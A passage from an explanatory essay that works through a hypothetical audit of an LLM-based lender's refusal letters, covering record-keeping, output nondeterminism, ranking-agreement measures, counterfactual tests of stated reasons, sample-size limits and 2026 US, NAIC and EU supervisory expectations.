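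## A worked audit of a batch of explanations

A hypothetical lender refuses 20,000 loan applications a year, and an auditor wants to know whether its refusal letters give the real reasons. An LLM estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender refuses anyone below 80%. In the same reply, the LLM ranks six factors by how much they counted against the applicant: debt-to-income ratio, card utilization, recent inquiries, missed payments, length of credit history and length of employment. It then writes a letter about the top three, and an employee can edit the letter. An ordinary scoring model would be easier to explain, but with this system the auditor needs every kind of test.

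The auditor draws 100 of the refusals at random and starts with the paperwork.

### The record behind one sentence

For each letter, the auditor asks for everything that went into it. The record for application 37 looks like this.

| Item | Application 37 |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Application form and credit report as they stood on March 3, with seven inquiries in the past year |
| Versions | Model version, prompt version 14, software libraries |
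| Settings | Temperature 0 (the least random setting), fixed random seed |
| Raw output | Estimate of 71%. Ranking: inquiries, debt ratio, employment, utilization, missed payments, credit history |
| Attributions, in points lost | Debt ratio 10, utilization 6, missed payments 3, inquiries 2, credit history 1, employment −1 |
| Draft letter | "You have several recent credit inquiries." |
| Final letter | "You have applied for credit too many times in the past year." |
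| Human edits | An employee rewrote the sentence at 10:42 |

The auditor works backward from the final sentence. The edit log shows that an employee wrote it to replace the LLM's draft. The draft was based on the first factor in the raw output, and the credit report does contain seven inquiries. But two came from landlords checking on a possible tenant, so the applicant had applied for credit only five times. The employee had replaced an accurate sentence with an inaccurate one, which the auditor could not have found out without the draft.

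In the SHAP attributions, which a separate program computed, inquiries rank fourth, with 2 points out of 21. The LLM's ranking and the attributions can't both be right about the main reason. The auditor can't tell from the record which is wrong, so they have to test the model.

Nine of the 100 records lack the draft letter, so nobody can tell whether the LLM or an employee chose the final words. The auditor reports these nine as untraceable, because replacing them with complete records would bias the sample if the lender keeps worse records of its more troublesome cases. All 100 have the inputs, prompt and raw output, which are enough for the remaining tests.

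*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes a fuller log for financial firms. Besides the prompt, reply and settings, the log records the version of any document collection the model searched and the passages it received. A lender whose LLM looks up the lending policy would need both, since the policy may have changed by the time of the audit. The paper's sample code also computes a hash of each output, a short string that changes if anyone alters the text.

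A lender that rents an LLM from another company can't keep a copy of the model, so it should run its audits while the model is still available. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "system fingerprint" to help track changes on its side. The fingerprint can show that the system has changed, but the lender can't use it to restore the old version.

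### Running each case ten times

The auditor sends each stored prompt to the LLM ten more times and checks the decisions before the reasons. In 91 cases the LLM's estimate stays below 80% every time. In the other nine it reaches 80% at least once, which would have got the applicant the loan. Those refusals depended partly on chance, so no list of financial factors fully explains them. The lender has to make the decision consistent before explaining it, for example by averaging several estimates or giving borderline files to a loan officer. The auditor reports these nine cases separately and compares reasons only in the other 91, because a run that approves the loan produces no reasons for refusal.

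Comparing the wording of the letters would be misleading, since the same reason can be phrased in different ways. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) avoided this problem by testing models on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single character. The lender's fixed list of six factors also avoids it. Here are three of the rankings for application 37.

| Factor | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
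|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Debt ratio | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Employment | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilization | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Credit history | 6 | 5 | 6 |

One measure is the *set overlap*, the share of distinct reasons that two runs have in common, as in the earlier comparison of FICO, SHAP and RESP. The letter uses the top three factors. Among these, runs 1 and 2 share inquiries and the debt ratio out of four distinct reasons, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Runs 1 and 3 give the same three reasons in a different order, so their overlap is 1.

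A rank correlation also takes account of the order. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of factors and *d* is the difference between a factor's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Between runs 1 and 2, every factor moves by one place, so Σ*d*² is 6 and *ρ* is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Between runs 1 and 3, two factors move by two places, so Σ*d*² is 8 and *ρ* is 0.77.

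Which pair is more alike depends on the measure. For this lender the overlap matters more, because it shows whether the applicant would have received different reasons. The correlation would matter more if her letter showed which reason came first. An overlap of 0.5 also indicates less agreement than it seems to, since picking three of the six factors at random would give about 0.37 on average.

Seven of the ten runs for application 37 produce the three reasons in the letter, and the other three replace employment with utilization. The ten runs form 45 pairs. The reasons are the same in 24 pairs and have an overlap of 0.5 in the other 21, so the average overlap is (24 + 10.5)/45 = 0.77.

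Of the 91 applicants in the batch, 62 get the same three reasons in every run. The other 29 have an average overlap of 0.70, which makes the average for all 91 about 0.90. Despite that high average, nearly a third of the applicants could have received a letter with different reasons. The true number is probably higher, because a set of reasons that changes in only 5% of runs would show no change in ten runs about 60% of the time.

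### Why identical prompts give different replies

An LLM gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. At temperatures above zero, the software picks the token partly at random. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one, so in theory identical prompts get identical replies.

In practice they often don't, because computers round numbers when they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

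*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast LLM software chooses the order in which it adds numbers according to the size of the job. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, so other requests that arrive at the same moment can alter the last digits of the applicant's probabilities. This makes no difference if one token is far ahead, but if "inquiries" and "debt" are almost tied for first place, it can swap them, which can then change the rest of the reply. Different graphics processors, drivers and software libraries can have the same effect.

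Khatchadourian and Franco measured how often replies vary on three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing database queries, and summarizing information for clients in a fixed format. They ran each of five models 16 times on each task at each temperature. The table shows the percentage of identical outputs at temperature zero.

| Model | Annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
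|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the first four models still wrote identical database queries every time, but their answers about annual reports matched only 25% to 88% of the time. A query has to follow a strict grammar, which leaves the model fewer ways to phrase it. A lender can similarly limit the model's phrasing by asking for factor names from a fixed list instead of a paragraph.

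Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that firms should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, not larger ones, for regulated work. Their evidence is too limited to support such a general rule. They tested only one model with more than 100 billion parameters, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the model's design or the software that ran it. They also attribute inconsistent replies to the architecture of large models, yet they cite work by Thinking Machines Lab that traced the problem to processing requests in batches and removed it with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. Before the fix, a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

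There are other reasons to be cautious about the percentages. Two outputs counted as different if a single character differed, so GPT-OSS-120B may often have given the same facts in other words. The sample was also small. With sixteen runs, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 100% extends down to 80.6%. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on queries at the more random setting (31%) than at temperature zero, which is probably chance. Khatchadourian and Franco discuss credit decisions, but none of the three tasks was a credit decision.

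Software that always adds numbers in the same order would make the letters for application 37 repeatable, but it would hide a near-tie between two reasons. The auditor can look for near-ties if the lender stores the probabilities of the tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studied these probabilities instead of the finished text, running each setup 50 times with different batch sizes and four kinds of graphics processor. It tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on general exam questions, so the auditor would have to repeat the measurement on the lender's system.

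### Changing one fact at a time

To find out what drove the estimate, the auditor changes one factor to a value typical of approved applicants, runs the application ten times and averages the estimates. This resembles the experiments that removed facts from medical questions, except that here the auditor has sensible replacement values. Without any changes, the estimate for application 37 averages 71%.

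| Factor | LLM's rank | Change | New estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 1 | 7 to 2 | 73% | +2 |
| Debt ratio | 2 | 46% to 30% | 82% | +11 |
| Employment | 3 | 1 year to 6 years | 70% | −1 |
| Utilization | 4 | 85% to 35% | 78% | +7 |
| Missed payments | 5 | 2 to 0 | 75% | +4 |
| Credit history | 6 | 4 years to 10 years | 72% | +1 |

The auditor must allow for random variation before drawing conclusions from these effects. If single estimates for the same file typically vary by 3 points, an average of ten varies by 3/√10, or about 0.95, and the difference between two such averages varies by about 1.34. Twice that is about 2.7, so the auditor treats any effect smaller than 3 points as unclear.

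By this standard, only one of the three reasons in the letter, the debt ratio, holds up. The letter omits card utilization and missed payments, which mattered more than the other two reasons it gives, inquiries and employment. The attributions correctly ranked inquiries fourth.

The 100 letters contain 300 reasons. The test confirms 213 of them and finds no clear effect for 66. For the other 21, giving the applicant the typical value lowers the estimate by at least 3 points, so her own value had helped her. A test that measured only the size of an effect would have counted these 21 as correct. At least one reason fails the test in 42 of the letters.

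The auditor also changes factors together, because changing them one at a time can miss overlapping reasons, as it would for the family refused public housing. Changing all three cited factors reverses 64 refusals, and changing the three uncited ones reverses 31. So the letters tend to name factors that matter, but in many cases the lender could have named others that were also decisive.

The LLM reads the whole application, so some of what influences its estimate isn't on the lender's list. To test for this, the auditor replaces each applicant's address with one in another part of the city. In four cases, all among the 42, the estimate moves by at least 5 points. None of these four letters could have been faithful, because the LLM couldn't rank the address as a reason. The lender may also have a discrimination problem.

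### Applications that couldn't exist

Changing one number can make a file inconsistent, as with the altered LendingClub loans. The applicant in case 37 earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,300 toward her debts, so the auditor can't just change her debt ratio to 30%.

The auditor could instead lower the applicant's debt payments by $800, to $1,500. But if those payments are on her credit cards, the balances should fall too, and the test then measures the effects of debt and utilization together. Taking the $800 off her student loan payment avoids this. Other factors are harder to separate. Removing two missed payments, for example, means editing every line of the credit report that mentions them.

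The safest method is to use only values that occur in similar real applications, then check the result against pairs of real applicants who differ mainly in the factor being tested. Real pairs are never perfectly matched, but they contain no impossible combinations of values. If the debt ratio has a large effect in the edited applications and none in the real pairs, the effect probably comes from the edits.

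The auditor should also make changes that ought to have no effect, such as a new application number or a different order for the fields. If these move the estimate by 1 point on average, an 11-point effect for the debt ratio is meaningful. If a new application number moved it by 8 points, the auditor would have to conclude that the LLM is too sensitive to trivial details for this test to work, and that its decisions are hard to defend.

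### Testing the test on a model with known drivers

So far the auditor has assumed that the feature-change test can tell true reasons from false ones. The auditor can check this by running the test on a model whose deciding factors are already known. The auditor writes a formula that starts at 95% and subtracts points for a high debt ratio, high utilization and missed payments, with an extra penalty when the first two occur together. The other three factors have no effect. The auditor adds random variation of about 3 points to make the formula's estimates as unsteady as the LLM's.

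The auditor then writes 100 letters about the formula's refusals. Fifty give only real reasons, and the other fifty each include one false reason. The test catches 45 of the 50 false letters (90%). It also wrongly flags 5 of the 50 true ones (10%), mostly because of random variation.

The auditor can use these rates to correct the lender's result. If a share *p* of the lender's letters is false, the test should flag 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of all the letters. It flagged 0.42, which gives *p* = 0.40, so about 40 of the 100 letters are false. By this estimate, the test caught 36 of them, missed 4 and wrongly flagged 6 true letters. The auditor should rerun a case many more times before accusing the lender over that particular letter.

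The correction works only if the formula is about as hard to test as the LLM. An LLM may combine facts in ways the auditor didn't think to include in the formula, so the test probably misses more false reasons in real letters than in letters based on the formula. The auditor can also use the formula to check the last stage of the lender's system, which writes the letters. If the prompt for that stage includes the formula's true ranking of factors, any letter that names a different factor contains an error introduced during writing.

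### A template that never changes

Suppose the lender learns that the reasons it gives vary between runs. It still has the LLM make the decisions but replaces the reasons with a template, which tells every refused applicant that she has too many recent inquiries, a short credit history and a short time in her job.

| Measure | LLM's reasons | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Same reasons in all ten runs | 62 of 91 | 91 of 91 |
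| Average overlap | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Letters with all three reasons confirmed | 58 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

The template would pass an audit that only reran cases or measured rank correlation. It fails the feature-change test because, for most applicants, at least one of the three factors made no clear difference.

Khatchadourian and Franco accept that repeatable outputs can be false, but they rate models as fully compliant for all regulated tasks when the models' outputs are identical every time. The template would also meet that standard.

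### What 100 letters can prove

Of 100 randomly chosen letters, 42 failed the test, which suggests that between about 33% and 52% of all 20,000 letters would fail (95% range). The lender clearly has a serious problem, and a bigger sample would only measure it more precisely.

Good results are harder to interpret. Suppose the lender redesigns its system and a new audit of 100 letters finds no failures, once extra runs have cleared the false alarms. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in 100 independent cases is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 2.95%. The auditor can therefore rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A 3% failure rate would affect 600 of 20,000 people a year. If the test still misses a tenth of false letters, the limit rises to about 3.3%.

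If no letters fail, dividing 3 by the number of letters checked gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 letters without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Rerunning each of the 100 cases ten times still gives a sample of 100, because the reruns involve the same applicants. The cases must also be independent. If the auditor took all 100 letters from one week in March, the audit would miss a faulty prompt that the lender introduced in April. A random sample from the whole year avoids this, but may contain few people from any one group. If only eight applicants are over 65 and all eight letters pass, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 31%.

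### What supervisors expect lenders and insurers to keep

No supervisor has published a procedure like this one for refusal letters, and the main American documents on AI in banking are guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance, as well as products bought from vendors. The agencies expect the new guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time.

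The new guidance wouldn't apply to the LLM in the example, because it says generative and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance" (quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, 2026). Even for ordinary models, the FDIC said that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism" (regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). But examiners can still object when weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law (KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

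The OCC's framework of November 4, 2026 partly fills the gap. In it, the OCC (2026) tells examiners what to consider when a bank uses generative or agentic AI, including for credit decisions. One of its sixteen components covers documentation and auditability. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are an example of the highest of the framework's four risk tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting is an example of the second highest.

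Law firms that have read the framework describe records much like those for application 37. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions records "sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions". According to Crowell & Moring, records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight worked, and a reviewer's role shouldn't be reduced to "a nominal click". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes banks may adapt validation to systems whose outputs vary, which would allow repeated runs like the auditor's.

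But the OCC doesn't require any of this. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Since November 2, 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners have been able to issue a formal criticism called a matter requiring attention only if they find an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses enough financial risk. A letter that gives a false reason could meet that standard because it violates Regulation B, but a missing draft letter probably wouldn't by itself. The records therefore help examiners mainly to find false letters, and a bank that keeps poor records may be harder to catch.

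State insurance regulators are developing a questionnaire for insurers called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) tested it in 12 states from March 2026 and planned to consider adopting it in November. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* lists the questionnaire's four parts, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that AI, how its high-risk systems work and what data they use. The answers would help a regulator choose which systems to examine, but they can't show whether a particular refusal letter is true.

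The tool covers software that only advises people. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted to exclude algorithms that don't make decisions on their own, but the working group refused because such systems still influence decisions, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). An insurer in UnitedHealth's position therefore couldn't leave out a program like nH Predict just because a physician signs the refusals.

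The EU's AI Act goes further and legally requires high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to keep logs of their operation, though the 2026 delay also covers this requirement. The logs would help an auditor with the first part of this work, but a lender with perfect logs could still send the template.
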